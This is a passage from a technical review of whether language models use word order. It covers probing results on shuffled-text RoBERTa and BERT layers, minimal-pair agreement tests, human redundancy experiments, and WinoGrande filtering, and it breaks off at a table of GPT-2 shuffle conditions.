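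On the bigram-shift task, guessing scores 50%, while a majority vote of crowd workers scored 98.0% on 1,000 test sentences. The human score falls short of 100% partly because a swap sometimes produces another acceptable sentence.

Swapping two words doesn't change which words a sentence contains, so a method that ignores order should do no better than chance. Conneau and colleagues tested three such baselines. A classifier given only the sentence's length scored 50.6%, one given only which words occur scored 49.5%, and a probe on the average of the sentence's word vectors scored 50.8%. A fourth baseline, which also counted pairs of adjacent words, reached 63.8%. Some swaps can therefore be detected from an unusual word pair, even by a classifier trained only on the probe's training sentences.

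### Scores of earlier encoders and BERT

Conneau and colleagues first tested recurrent and convolutional encoders. The recurrent network reads a sentence in both directions, and its vector is either its last state or the largest value each dimension reaches in the sentence. The table gives accuracy on bigram shift in percent.

| What the encoder learned to do | Recurrent, last state | Recurrent, largest values | Convolutional |
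|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random weights) | 49.8 | 70.6 | 62.0 |
| Reproduce the sentence | 62.0 | 71.9 | 71.9 |
| Translate it into French | 62.3 | 73.7 | 67.9 |
| Predict the next sentence | 60.1 | 73.8 | 73.4 |
| Natural language inference | 54.5 | 65.1 | 70.7 |
| Produce its parse tree | 78.6 | 82.1 | 83.6 |

One of the untrained networks reached 70.6% on bigram shift. Its input was pretrained word vectors, and Conneau and colleagues note that multiplying these by a random recurrent matrix roughly encodes position. The probe then learned from its 100,000 examples which arrangements suggest that words were swapped. An encoder can therefore score 70% on this task without having learned anything about word order.

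In 2019, as Sinha and colleagues recount, Jawahar and colleagues applied the ten tasks to BERT, a transformer, and argued that it holds surface information in its lower layers, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher (2024), in *Topic Aware Probing*, later ran bigram shift on every layer of BERT and RoBERTa. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the probe ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other, so guessing gives 0.5.

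BERT's AUC rose from 0.533 in the first layer to 0.693 in the second and 0.862 in the third. It peaked at 0.945 in the ninth of the 12 layers and fell to 0.922 in the last. RoBERTa started higher, at 0.742, and peaked at 0.939 in the tenth layer. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher suggest that the last layers do slightly worse because pretraining adapts them to predicting words.

The weak start is partly a result of how they built the sentence vectors. They averaged the vectors of all tokens in a layer. Before the first layer, each token's vector is essentially its word embedding *w* plus its position embedding *p*, so the average for *n* tokens is

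(1/n) · Σ wᵢ + (1/n) · Σ pᵢ

Swapping two words changes neither sum. Order can affect the average only after the network has combined words non-linearly with their positions or neighbours, which takes a few layers.

### The shuffled models on bigram shift

Sinha and colleagues trained probes on the final layer of their RoBERTa models, using three pretrained versions of each. The last column of the table applies the same idea as the earlier comparison of GLUE scores, with chance as the baseline:

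share of margin = (accuracy − 50) / (81.82 − 50)

| Pretraining | Accuracy on bigram shift | Share of the natural model's margin over chance |
|---|---|---|
| Natural order | 81.82 | 100% |
| Runs of four shuffled | 76.12 | 82% |
| Runs of three shuffled | 77.36 | 86% |
| Runs of two shuffled | 75.44 | 80% |
| Single words shuffled | 58.37 | 26% |
| Random words, natural frequency | 57.42 | 23% |

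On bigram shift, the word-shuffled model keeps about a quarter of the margin. It kept 84% of the benefit of pretraining on the seven GLUE and PAWS tasks scored by accuracy, so bigram shift detects a loss that those tasks mostly miss. The word-shuffled model also scores less than one point higher on bigram shift than the unigram model, whose pretraining text contained no real sentences. Learning which words occur together in a sentence therefore hardly helps a model detect that two of them have been swapped.

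The 7 or 8 points that both models score above chance probably don't come from knowledge of English word order. Both models receive the position of every token, and the probe can learn from its own examples how words and positions usually combine. The untrained recurrent network scored higher this way than either model, although it had better word vectors and the researchers built its sentence vector differently.

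Accuracy rises by 17 points when the shuffle moves runs of two words instead of single words, and longer runs add at most two more points. Runs of three give slightly higher accuracy than runs of four, and the difference is larger than the variation between pretrained models.

### Local word sequences or syntax

Conneau and colleagues classified bigram shift as a syntactic task, but the jump from single words to pairs suggests that it mostly tests whether short word sequences look normal. Swapping two neighbouring words in the middle of a sentence changes only three adjacent pairs. For example, swapping "old" and "dog" in "my old dog bit the man" gives "my dog old bit the man", which contains the unusual pairs "dog old" and "old bit". A model trained on millions of intact pairs can detect these without representing how the rest of the sentence fits together.

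Some swaps can't be detected just by checking whether each pair of adjacent words is common. In "What you are doing out there?", the pairs "What you", "you are" and "are doing" are all common, and the first four words also begin the correct sentence "What you are doing is dangerous". Detecting the swap requires the whole sentence. Cases like this may account for part of the 6-point gap between the natural-order model and the model trained on runs of two, and part of the larger gap between the natural-order model and people.

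Syntax and local word sequences also overlap. In English, an article comes before its noun and an auxiliary usually comes before the main verb, often right next to it, so a model that learns which word pairs are normal also learns some grammar. The encoders trained to produce parse trees had the best bigram-shift score in each of the three architectures, which shows that learning syntax helps with the task. But producing a parse tree also requires an encoder to track the order of the parts of speech, which alone would reveal many swaps.

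Coordination inversion, another of the ten tasks, uses sentences with two clauses and swaps the clauses in half of them. "The dog bit the man, so he went to a doctor" becomes "He went to a doctor, so the dog bit the man." The swap preserves nearly all the local sequences and changes only the large-scale order. The natural-order model scored 70.87% and the model trained on runs of two scored 59.46%, which preserves 45% of the margin over chance, compared with 80% on bigram shift. Training on runs of four preserved only 54%. Pairs of words are therefore enough for most of the performance on bigram shift, but not for detecting a change in the order of clauses.

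### The other tasks in the collection

The remaining tasks depend far less on word order. The table shows percent accuracy for the models that Sinha and colleagues trained. The last column shows the baseline that Conneau and colleagues used, which averages word vectors from fastText, a relative of word2vec.

| Task | Natural order | Single words shuffled | Random words | Averaged word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
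| Sentence length (six ranges) | 78.92 | 88.33 | 86.69 | 66.6 |
| Which of 1,000 words occurs | 31.83 | 64.03 | 36.60 | 91.6 |
| Depth of the parse tree | 35.97 | 40.24 | 32.53 | 37.1 |
| Sequence of top-level phrases | 78.26 | 70.94 | 61.54 | 68.1 |
| Tense of the main verb | 87.83 | 87.88 | 68.45 | 89.1 |
| Number of the subject | 85.05 | 83.49 | 71.25 | 82.1 |
| Number of the object | 75.94 | 83.44 | 66.63 | 79.8 |
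| Has a word been replaced? | 58.40 | 56.51 | 50.06 | 54.2 |
| Have the clauses been swapped? | 70.87 | 56.98 | 56.26 | 54.8 |

The word-shuffled model matches the natural-order model on tense and beats it by 7.5 points on the number of the object (singular or plural). Both tasks in principle require finding the main clause and then the right word in it, but the other words in the sentence usually indicate the answer. Conneau and colleagues found that the main verb's tense was also the most common tense in the sentence in 95.2% of the test examples. For number, this was true of 75.9% of the subjects and 78.7% of the objects. The training and test sets have no target words in common, but this does not remove the redundancy within each sentence.

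An average of word vectors, which contains no word order, scores 89.1% on tense. The unigram model scores 68.45%, and the word-shuffled model scores about 19 points higher because it was trained on which words share a sentence. For tense, a probing score close to a normal model's therefore reflects co-occurrence statistics almost entirely.

More surprisingly, the natural-order model does worse than the word-shuffled one on some tasks. A probe identifies the target word in a sentence from its vectors only half as often, 31.83% of the time against 64.03%. The natural-order model may still have kept the words. The 2018 encoders that learned to reproduce their input scored between 16.8% and 23.3% on the same task, although they could hardly have reproduced a sentence without storing its words. Conneau and colleagues conjecture that these encoders stored the words in a form too complex for the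 probe. A model trained on natural text may likewise mix each word with its context until a small classifier can no longer separate them, especially in the final layer. A difference between two probing scores can therefore reflect how accessible the information is as well as how much there is.

Sinha and colleagues argue that these results challenge the view that BERT's success on the ten tasks shows it recovering the stages of traditional grammatical analysis. The challenge is convincing for tense, number and tree depth, since a model trained only on shuffled sentences does about as well. It is weaker for the top-level phrases, where the word-shuffled model trails by 7 points, and it fails for bigram shift and coordination inversion.

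### Probes that parse sentences

Dependency parsing looks like a more demanding test. The probe has to find each word's grammatical head, such as the verb a subject belongs to or the noun an adjective modifies, and its score is the percentage of words it attaches to the correct head. Sinha and colleagues trained a linear probe and a small neural network on two collections of parsed sentences, the English Web Treebank (12,543 training sentences) and the Penn Treebank (39,832).

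| Pretraining | Web Treebank, network | Web Treebank, linear | Penn Treebank, network | Penn Treebank, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural order | 80.41 | 66.26 | 86.99 | 66.47 |
| Runs of four shuffled | 78.04 | 65.61 | 85.62 | 66.49 |
| Runs of two shuffled | 78.22 | 64.96 | 84.72 | 64.69 |
| Single words shuffled | 69.26 | 56.24 | 79.43 | 57.20 |
| Random words, natural frequency | 74.15 | 65.69 | 80.07 | 57.28 |

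The unigram model scores at least as high as the word-shuffled model in every column. Some of these differences are small enough to be noise, because scores on the Web Treebank vary by up to 7 points between pretrained versions. A probe on the unigram model's vectors finds the right head for 74% of words, even though that model was pretrained on random words. That accuracy must come largely from the parsed sentences on which the probe trained.

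The natural-order model's lead over the unigram model is better evidence about pretraining than the raw scores. The lead is 6 to 9 points in three of the columns but only 0.6 points in the fourth, which is for the linear probe on the Web Treebank.

The differences nearly disappear with a more powerful probe. When Sinha and colleagues put an advanced parser with its own recurrent layers on top of the models, all six scored between 90.5% and 91.2% on the Web Treebank and between 95.4% and 95.9% on the Penn Treebank. The word-shuffled model scored slightly higher than the natural-order one on both. The researchers suspect that the parser learns most of the task by itself. It also compresses the model's vectors to 100 dimensions, so the pretrained model has little influence on the result.

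For the smaller probes they used Pareto probing, which is meant to guard against this by weighing a probe's accuracy against its complexity. It made little difference here. On the Web Treebank, the combined measure was 0.528 for the natural-order model, 0.529 for runs of two, 0.510 for the unigram model and 0.489 for the word-shuffled one.

### Minimal-pair tests of agreement

For the minimal-pair tests, Sinha and colleagues masked one word, usually a verb, and compared the probabilities the model gave to the correct and incorrect forms. In "The keys to the cabinet ___ on the table", the model is correct if it gives "are" a higher probability than "is", so random guessing would score 50%.

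They used three datasets. Linzen and colleagues collected sentences from Wikipedia in which at least one other noun comes between the subject and the verb, like "cabinet" in the example. Gulordava and colleagues replaced words with random ones of the same grammatical type, so that models couldn't rely on meaning. Marvin and Linzen constructed pairs of sentences for a range of grammatical patterns.

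| Pretraining | Linzen and colleagues | Gulordava and colleagues | Marvin and Linzen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural order | 91.17 | 68.66 | 88.05 |
| Runs of four shuffled | 66.93 | 69.47 | 70.66 |
| Runs of three shuffled | 64.60 | 66.10 | 73.82 |
| Runs of two shuffled | 61.27 | 60.20 | 73.95 |
| Single words shuffled | 58.96 | 68.10 | 70.69 |
| Random words, natural frequency | 65.36 | 60.88 | 50.10 |

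On the first and third datasets, every shuffled model trails the natural-order model by at least 14 points. The model trained on two-word runs kept 80% of the margin over chance on bigram shift but keeps 27% on the Wikipedia sentences. Keeping word pairs intact helps little when another noun separates the subject from its verb.

The second dataset does not separate the models. The natural-order model scores only 68.66% on it, and the standard deviations reach 14 points for the word-shuffled model and 24 for the unigram model.

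Accuracy overstates how well the shuffled models do, because it counts any preference for the correct verb form, however small. On the Wikipedia sentences with one intervening noun, the natural-order model gave the correct form an average of 25 percentage points more probability than the incorrect one. The difference was 4 points for the model trained on runs of four and 0.08 points for the word-shuffled model, and it rounded to zero for the unigram model.

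The unigram model gives both verb forms such low probabilities that a slight bias can decide its score. In the original Wikipedia sentences with four intervening nouns, the correct verb was singular in 206 of 257 cases, so always choosing the singular would score 80.2%, close to the unigram model's 80.0%. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated some examples until singular and plural verbs were equally frequent. The unigram model still scored 76.3% on this group, which they attribute to its extremely low probabilities for both forms. Its apparent lead over the word-shuffled model on the first dataset is therefore weak evidence that it handles agreement better.

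In the simplest constructed sentences, where the verb comes right after its subject, the natural-order model favoured the correct form by 31.4 percentage points and the model trained on runs of four by 30.6. When a prepositional phrase separated the subject and verb, as in "the dog near the trees barks", the margins were 27.1 points for the natural-order model and 0.9 for the other. The second model's training text often kept a subject next to its verb, but rarely kept the whole stretch from a subject to a distant verb.

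### Why the two kinds of test disagree

The shuffled models score close to the natural-order model on many probing tasks but far below it on minimal-pair tests. One reason is that the words alone reveal more about the answer in the probing tasks. In the tense and number tasks, most of the other words in the sentence agree with the answer, while agreement tests often include a noun that suggests the wrong verb form. For example, the presence of "keys", "cabinet" and "table" in a sentence gives a model little basis for choosing between "are" and "is" without information about word order.

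A second reason is that the probe itself can learn how English arranges words. It is trained on between 12,000 and 100,000 labelled sentences in normal order, and the vectors it receives contain the words and, for any model with position embeddings, some trace of their positions. The advanced parser is the extreme case, but reducing the probe's capacity does not solve the problem, since even a linear probe barely separated the natural-order model from the unigram model on the Web Treebank.

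Researchers often add a control to detect such learning. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher cite Hewitt and Liang's warning that a strong probe can learn a task without using the information in the representation, so they also trained their probe on a random vector for each sentence. It scored 0.498 on bigram shift, no better than chance. This rules out the probe succeeding with no information at all, but not learning word order from vectors that merely record words and positions, because a random vector records neither. An untrained encoder and a model pretrained on random words are stricter controls, and probes on these scored up to 70.6% and 57.42% respectively on bigram shift.

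Minimal-pair tests have the opposite weakness. They require the model to make good predictions on ordered text, which a model trained only on shuffled sentences has never seen. Some of its errors may come from the unfamiliar input, and it might correct them after a little training on normal text, much as it learned to solve PAWS in fine-tuning. But the minimal-pair results are better evidence of whether pretraining on shuffled text taught the model English agreement, because they test the model before any training on normal text. They indicate that it learned very little about agreement.

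### Averaged vectors and graded shuffles

Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher measured how much probing tasks depend on a sentence's topic, which they define through word co-occurrence. They sorted sentences into topics, trained a probe on one topic and tested it on the same topic and on others. Changing the topic lowered the AUC by at most 0.026 for bigram shift, but by 0.118 for an idiom-recognition task with averaged GloVe vectors. The tasks that depended least on topic also tended to be the hardest for BERT and RoBERTa.

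Averaged GloVe vectors scored 0.509 on bigram shift, about the same as random vectors. The researchers conclude that GloVe encodes mainly topic, but the averaging alone explains the score. A sentence and its swapped version have the same average, so no set of fixed word vectors could do better. The result does confirm that bigram shift is free of lexical cues, as the 2018 baselines had indicated.

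Du and Ma (2026), in *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion*, measured sensitivity to word order without a probe. They studied models that generate text by gradually refining vectors, and wanted to know which kinds of vectors preserve word order. They shuffled texts in blocks of eight, four, two and finally single words, then calculated the cosine similarity between the average vector of the original and that of the shuffled text. A similarity of 1 means the two averages point in the same direction.

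As the shuffled blocks shrank from eight words to one, the similarity for T5's contextual vectors fell steadily from 0.906 to 0.729. For BERT, it fell from 0.890 to 0.724. These models evidently respond to how disordered a text is, not only to whether it is intact. T5's input embeddings, which are the same for a word in every context, stayed near 0.90 at every level of shuffling.

That last figure is odd, because reordering a fixed set of vectors cannot change their average, so the similarity should be 1. Something other than order must account for the 0.1 difference, perhaps how the program tokenized or truncated the shuffled texts. If the contextual vectors have the same offset, shuffling blocks of eight words hardly affected them, and most of the effect of order is in the further drop to about 0.73.

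Averaging also hides information that the individual vectors hold. When Du and Ma compared only the first token's input embedding before and after the shuffle, the similarity fell sharply because the first word was usually different. The averaged vectors of RoBERTa and GPT-2 changed less than those of T5 and BERT, yet RoBERTa's did almost as well as BERT's on bigram shift, with a best AUC of 0.939 against 0.945. The smaller change therefore doesn't show that RoBERTa is less sensitive to order, since a probe can detect a small but consistent difference that barely affects the cosine.

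In T5, at least, much of the information about word order seems to lie in small differences between its vectors. Du and Ma compressed these 512-dimensional vectors to the 32 directions of greatest variation. This raised the similarity between the original and the fully shuffled text from 0.777 to 0.966, so the compression removed most of what distinguished the two.

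## Sentences and tasks in which order decides the answer

Most people can tell who did the chopping from the words "chef", "chopped" and "onion" in any order, so the word order of "the chef chopped the onion" is redundant. If most sentences are like this, a model that doesn't use word order could still do well on tests drawn from ordinary text. How often is word order redundant, and what do models do when it isn't?

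### People guessing who did what

Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022), in *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*, reduced clauses from real English texts to a verb, its subject and its object. They showed people the verb followed by the two nouns in random order, as in "chewed bone dog", and asked which noun performed the action. In four versions of the experiment, people chose correctly between 88.0% and 89.7% of the time (chance was 50%). Russian speakers scored 86.7% on Russian clauses without case endings.

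Mahowald and colleagues conclude that at most 10% to 15% of such clauses need grammar to show who did what. That is probably too low, because an accuracy of 89% includes lucky guesses. Suppose the words settle the matter in a share *r* of the clauses and people guess at random on the rest. Their accuracy is then

a = r + (1 − r)/2

so r = 2a − 1. With *a* at 0.89, the words settle 78% of the clauses and the other 22% need grammar. The share would be only 11% if people got all the remaining clauses wrong because the words pointed to the wrong noun. The true figure is probably in between, since people chose the wrong noun more often than the right one for about 5% of the clauses.

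Clauses with an animate subject and an inanimate object, such as "guys cooked food", were the easiest. Clauses with the reverse pattern, such as "shops have owners", were the hardest. Clauses with two animate nouns were also difficult, because "Petrarch meets Laura" is as plausible as "Laura meets Petrarch". In the English sample, about 10% of clauses had two animate nouns and about 5% had an inanimate subject and an animate object.

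The experiment left out clauses with pronouns, which made up about 85% of the original English sample. Pronouns often reveal their role by their form ("they" or "them"), and 66% of the pronoun clauses that the researchers checked had such a form. Assuming that people would guess the others correctly 88% of the time, they estimate the overall accuracy without word order as

0.15 × 0.88 + 0.85 × (0.66 + 0.34 × 0.88) ≈ 94.7%

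Co-occurrence statistics give about the same accuracy. The researchers trained a small neural network to pick the subject from the fastText vectors of the three words. Its median accuracy across text collections in 30 languages was 87%. It averaged 89% for languages with case marking, where the words kept their case endings, and 82% for the others.

All these figures concern three words from one clause. Mahowald and colleagues note that it would be harder to work out how the parts of a long sentence fit together without grammar. But their participants did not see the surrounding text, which often helps.

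The paper offers an explanation for why English keeps a strict word order even though it is usually redundant. If a language put the subject first only 70% of the time, and dogs bit men 99 times as often as men bit dogs, a listener who heard "man bit dog" should give the man only a 2% chance of being the biter, since the odds are (0.7 × 1) to (0.3 × 99). Speakers can report the unlikely event only if the order is reliable, so they must also use it in sentences that don't need it.

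### Grading essays without word order

Landauer, Laham and colleagues (1997), in *How Well Can Passage Meaning be Derived without Using Word Order?*, asked a similar question about whole passages. They used latent semantic analysis (LSA), which counts how often each word occurs in each passage. A matrix factorization then compresses the table of counts to fewer dimensions, so that words used in similar passages get similar vectors even if they never occur together. The vector for an essay is the average of its words' vectors, so it contains no information about their order.

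In the main experiment, 94 students wrote essays of about 250 words on the human heart and took a short-answer test on the same subject. Two professional readers graded the essays. LSA, trained on 27 encyclopedia articles, graded them by two methods. One used the scores the readers had given to the ten most similar essays, and the other used the essay's similarity to a section of a biology textbook. Both also used the length of the essay's vector, which reflects how much relevant vocabulary the essay contains.

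| Correlation between | Heart essays |
|---|---|
| The two readers | 0.77 |
| LSA (similar essays) and the readers' average | 0.77 |
| LSA (textbook) and the readers' average | 0.72 |
| The readers' average and the short-answer test | 0.70 |
| LSA (similar essays) and the short-answer test | 0.81 |
| LSA (textbook) and the short-answer test | 0.77 |

LSA's grades therefore matched the readers' grades about as closely as the readers' grades matched each other, and they predicted the test results slightly better than the readers' grades did. Essay length does not explain this, because the number of words had almost no correlation with either the grades or the test results. On 273 psychology essays, the correlation was 0.65 between the two readers and 0.64 between LSA and their average.

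The textbook method is the better test of how much order matters, because the other method uses grades from people who read the essays in order. LSA can also predict grades well without understanding each sentence. "Arteries carry blood from the heart to the body" and "arteries carry blood to the heart from the body" contain the same words, so LSA would give them the same vector. Its grades can still be accurate if students who know the right vocabulary usually also know which way the blood flows. Landauer and colleagues acknowledge that order matters for meanings such as "who bit whom", but argue that such examples reveal little about how much word order contributes to an average passage.

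### Subjects and objects in BERT's layers

A model can often find the subject of a sentence with or without word order, which makes it difficult to tell whether the model uses order. Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order... except when it matters*, addressed this problem by looking at nouns in unexpected roles. For each layer of BERT and GPT-2, they trained a probe, a small neural network, to tell from a noun's vector whether it was a subject or an object. The training data were 864 subjects and 864 objects from parsed English sentences. Another probe used only the fixed word embeddings, without positions.

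A noun counted as prototypical if its role in the sentence matched the embedding probe's classification. If the probe classified "chef" as a subject, then "chef" was prototypical as a subject and non-prototypical as an object. By definition, the embedding probe's accuracy is therefore 100% on prototypical nouns and 0% on non-prototypical ones. The important result is how accuracy changes in later layers.

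In BERT, the probe's accuracy on prototypical nouns was high in every layer. On non-prototypical nouns, the probe mostly predicted the word's usual role in the early layers and identified the actual role reliably only after the middle of the network. Most nouns in ordinary text are prototypical, so the average accuracy was high in every layer. Someone who looked only at the average would conclude that BERT represents grammatical role from the lowest layer on. GPT-2 behaved similarly.

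The later layers might still detect an unusual role from the other words in the sentence rather than from their order. To rule this out, Papadimitriou and colleagues swapped the subject and object in real sentences, producing examples such as "A hand raises her girl." The two versions have the same bag of words, so a masked model without position information would give "hand" the same vector in both. In BERT's higher layers, the probes classified the nouns in both versions with high accuracy, which co-occurrence statistics of any order cannot explain.

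The probes might be using a simpler rule, since English subjects usually come earlier in the sentence than objects. The researchers therefore trained and tested probes on sentences with locally scrambled words, none of which had moved more than two places. These probes did no better than chance on non-prototypical nouns, which suggests that a noun's rough position is not enough. The control is imperfect because even this mild scramble can reverse a subject and an object. In "the chef chopped the onion", moving each noun two places towards the other puts "onion" before "chef".

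These results help explain why, in the test-time experiments, BERT's score on inference examples about who did what to whom barely changed when Hessel and Schofield fine-tuned it on shuffled words. Since BERT does represent unexpected roles, the likelier reason is that most of those examples could be answered from the words alone, although the probes don't show that BERT uses its information about roles.

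### The shuffled models on SuperGLUE and WinoGrande

BERT and GPT-2 were pretrained on normal text, but Abdou and colleagues tested whether models pretrained on shuffled text could handle tasks that depend more on word order than GLUE does. They took the RoBERTa models from the shuffled-pretraining experiment and fine-tuned them on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, and on WinoGrande, a large set of questions about what a blank in a sentence refers to.

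SuperGLUE includes BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and COPA (choosing the more plausible alternative). In MultiRC, a question about a passage can have several correct answers. In ReCoRD, the model fills a gap in a statement about a news article with a name from the article. In Words in Context, the task is to judge whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, and in CommitmentBank, it is to judge whether a writer is committed to the truth of a clause. The Winograd schemas are questions about what a pronoun refers to.

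The last column of the table shows how much the word-shuffled model keeps of the natural-order model's lead over the unigram model, which was pretrained on random words:

share kept = (single words shuffled − random words) / (natural order − random words)

| Task | Natural order | Runs of four shuffled | Runs of two shuffled | Single words shuffled | Random words | No position embeddings | Share kept |
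|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 61.6 | 60.8 | 60.3 | 59.7 | 56.1 | 55.6 | 65% |
| MultiRC, single answers (F1) | 67.8 | 66.2 | 64.8 | 66.2 | 52.6 | 52.8 | 89% |
| MultiRC, whole questions | 21.9 | 18.2 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 6.4 | 3.8 | 55% |
| BoolQ | 77.6 | 73.5 | 73.1 | 72.4 | 66.7 | 66.0 | 52% |
| Words in Context | 67.4 | 62.4 | 63.0 | 63.0 | 57.3 | 55.4 | 56% |
| CommitmentBank (F1) | 88.2 | 87.9 | 86.6 | 79.7 | 65.6 | 63.5 | 62% |
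| ReCoRD (F1) | 73.5 | 64.6 | 63.1 | 61.1 | 31.0 | 23.8 | 71% |
| Winograd schemas | 73.5 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 62.9 | 65.1 | 63.1 | none |
| WinoGrande | 62.9 | 59.5 | 57.6 | 55.7 | 51.7 | 52.7 | 36% |

Abdou and colleagues divide the tasks into two groups. On COPA and MultiRC, the word-shuffled model lost an average of 1.75 points, even less than on GLUE. On the other six tasks it lost an average of 8.1 points. They attribute the difference to the context-sensitive inferences those six tasks require.

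The division is less clear than it looks. The natural-order model scored only 61.6% on COPA, where guessing scores 50%, so its score had little room to fall. The word-shuffled model kept a smaller share of that lead over guessing on COPA than on ReCoRD, although it lost over 12 points on ReCoRD. It kept 82% of the lead on the GLUE tasks and PAWS, so nearly all the SuperGLUE tasks show a greater proportional loss than GLUE did. On MultiRC, the loss is small when each answer counts separately, but when every answer to a question has to be right, the score falls from 21.9 to 15.0, almost a third.

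For most of these tasks, keeping short runs of words intact doesn't help much. The model trained with runs of four words intact was still 9 points behind the natural-order model on ReCoRD and 4 points behind on BoolQ. On CommitmentBank, however, keeping runs of two intact recovered most of the loss. Local word order was enough for most of the performance on bigram shift, but ReCoRD and BoolQ seem to require word order over longer spans.

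Pretraining on real but shuffled sentences gave the model no advantage on the Winograd schemas. The word-shuffled model scored 62.9%, about the same as the model without position embeddings (63.1%) and slightly less than the one pretrained on random words (65.1%). This version of the task has true-or-false answers, so a model may be able to score 63% to 65% just by favouring the more common answer.

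One Winograd schema reads, "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him." To identify "he", a reader has to know who did the explaining. Swapping the two names reverses the answer but keeps the same words, so a model that ignores word order can get only one of the two versions right.

On WinoGrande, the word-shuffled model scored 55.7% and the natural-order model 62.9%. Guessing would score about 50%, so the shuffled model kept 44% of the natural-order model's advantage over chance (5.7 of 12.9 points). The correct answers are evenly balanced in the validation set, according to *WinoWhat* (2025), so a model can't gain by always favouring one option.

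Even the natural-order model was weak on this task. *WinoWhat* lists 80.2% for the largest Llama 2 model and 87.5% for GPT-4, while people score 94%. Shuffled pretraining might reduce a stronger model's accuracy much more, but these results can't show by how much.

Abdou and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning alone can't teach a model as much about word order as such tasks require. This may depend on the size of a task's training set, since the word-shuffled model did well on PAWS, which has a large one.

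### Filtering out the easy examples

Some questions about pronouns can be answered without word order. In "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators", "predators" is associated with lions, which is enough to identify what "they" refers to. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) cite an earlier finding that word associations could solve 13.5% of the original Winograd schemas, and they tried to remove such shortcuts from their own dataset, *WinoGrande*.

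They asked crowd workers to write pairs of nearly identical sentences in which a changed word reverses the answer. For example, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because it is too large, or because it is too small. Other workers checked the questions and rejected any that word association near the pronoun could settle, which left 53,000. A program called AfLite then filtered them:

1. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions, discarded these and used the model to turn each of the other 47,000 into a vector.
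2. AfLite trained 64 linear classifiers on these vectors, each on a different random set of 10,000 questions, and tested them on the rest.
3. It removed up to 500 of the questions that at least 75% of the classifiers had answered correctly when tested on them.
4. It repeated the training and removal until fewer than 500 questions qualified in a round.

The final dataset has 12,282 questions. Abdou and colleagues note that WinoGrande and ReCoRD, two of the tasks with large losses, both use filtering. They argue that removing examples that models can solve using higher-order statistics forces them to rely at least partly on word order.

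This is plausible, but AfLite doesn't specifically remove questions that can be solved without word order. Sakaguchi and colleagues give an example of a question it filtered out, in which a monkey loved to play with balls but ignored blocks "because he found them exciting". The shortcut is to match the positive word "exciting" with whatever the monkey loved, but this still depends on word order to link "loved" to the balls and "ignored" to the blocks. The researchers also tried a filter based on the PMI between single words and the answers, and it barely reduced the bias that AfLite removed.

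Not all of the filtered questions depend on word order, either. Trophies go into suitcases, not the reverse, so a bag of words is in principle enough to work out which is too large. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) reports that many of the remaining sentences don't meet the criteria for Winograd schemas, and that AfLite often removed only one sentence of a pair.

Filtering can't be the whole explanation, since the loss was complete on the Winograd schemas, which experts wrote by hand. Sakaguchi and colleagues released the 31,000 questions that AfLite removed. If Abdou and colleagues are right, the gap between the natural-order and word-shuffled models should be smaller on those questions.

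### Shuffling only the distant context

Whether order matters also depends on how far the words are from the word being predicted. O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, studied this with GPT-2-style models trained on English Wikipedia. They altered the more distant part of the text before a word and measured how much usable information (information that helps the model predict that word) this removed. For example, if adding intact distant text lowers the model's average loss by 0.10 and adding the same text shuffled lowers it by 0.09, shuffling has removed 10% of the usable information.

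In their abstract, O'Connor and Andreas report that shuffling the words within sentences and deleting every word except the nouns each removed less than 15% of the usable information in both mid- and long-range contexts. The figure is more reliable for mid-range contexts, because the paper's detailed results show larger losses at long range. These results suggest that much of what distant text contributes is its topic and the things it mentions, which a list of nouns can convey.

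The percentage refers only to the improvement in prediction that comes from the distant text. When Haviv and colleagues shuffled all the tokens before the target, including the nearest ones, their causal model's predictions became much worse. Part of that decline may come from unfamiliar input, but the contrast suggests that causal models need order mainly in the nearby text.

### What an average score can hide

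If a share *p* of the examples in a test needs word order, a model's average accuracy is

average = (1 − p) · (accuracy on redundant examples) + p · (accuracy on examples that need order)

When *p* is small, the average score is weak evidence of whether a model can use word order. Suppose a program ignores order and always picks the more plausible subject. Using the rough proportions from Mahowald and colleagues, suppose it guesses on the 10% of clauses with two animate nouns, gets the 5% with an inanimate subject and an animate object wrong, and gets the rest right. It would score 90%, even though it would always take the chef to be the subject of "the onion chopped the chef".

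Small differences between models are ambiguous for the same reason. The word-shuffled RoBERTa lost an average of 3.3 points on the GLUE tasks and PAWS. On a task with two possible answers, a model would lose that much if it fell from perfect accuracy to guessing on 6.6% of the examples and stayed the same on the rest, or if it became slightly worse across all of them.

Sorting the examples can show where word order matters. Papadimitriou and colleagues separated examples with expected roles from those with unexpected roles. Abdou and colleagues probed the shuffled models for grammatical links between words and grouped the results by distance. The gap between the word-shuffled model and the natural-order model was smallest for links between adjacent words. PAWS and the agreement tests instead use examples chosen so that the words alone give little help.

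## Generative models trained on shuffled text

Sinha and colleagues judged their RoBERTa models trained on shuffled text mostly by how well they did after fine-tuning. A causal model can be judged more directly, by how well it predicts the next token of shuffled text. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) used this measure in *Mission* to test whether language models learn "impossible" languages, which no human could acquire, as easily as real ones. Noam Chomsky and others had argued that the models do, and therefore reveal nothing about human language. Linguists don't agree on which languages are impossible, so Kallini and colleagues chose cases that they considered beyond dispute, including English with its words in random order.

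### GPT-2 on shuffled English

Kallini and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer causal model, from scratch on altered versions of BabyLM. BabyLM contains about 100 million English words, an amount meant to match the language available to a child. They trained five models with different random seeds on each version, and each model went through about 9.7 million sentences about 11 times.

They shuffled the text after tokenization, which separated the pieces of words. This closes the main leak that Abdou and colleagues had found in the RoBERTa corpus. They included deterministic shuffles as a deliberate condition, whereas those in the RoBERTa corpus seem to have been an accident of using one seed. The table shows the shuffles applied to a sentence of nine tokens, including the full stop.

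| Version | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | None | my old dog bit the man last Tuesday . |
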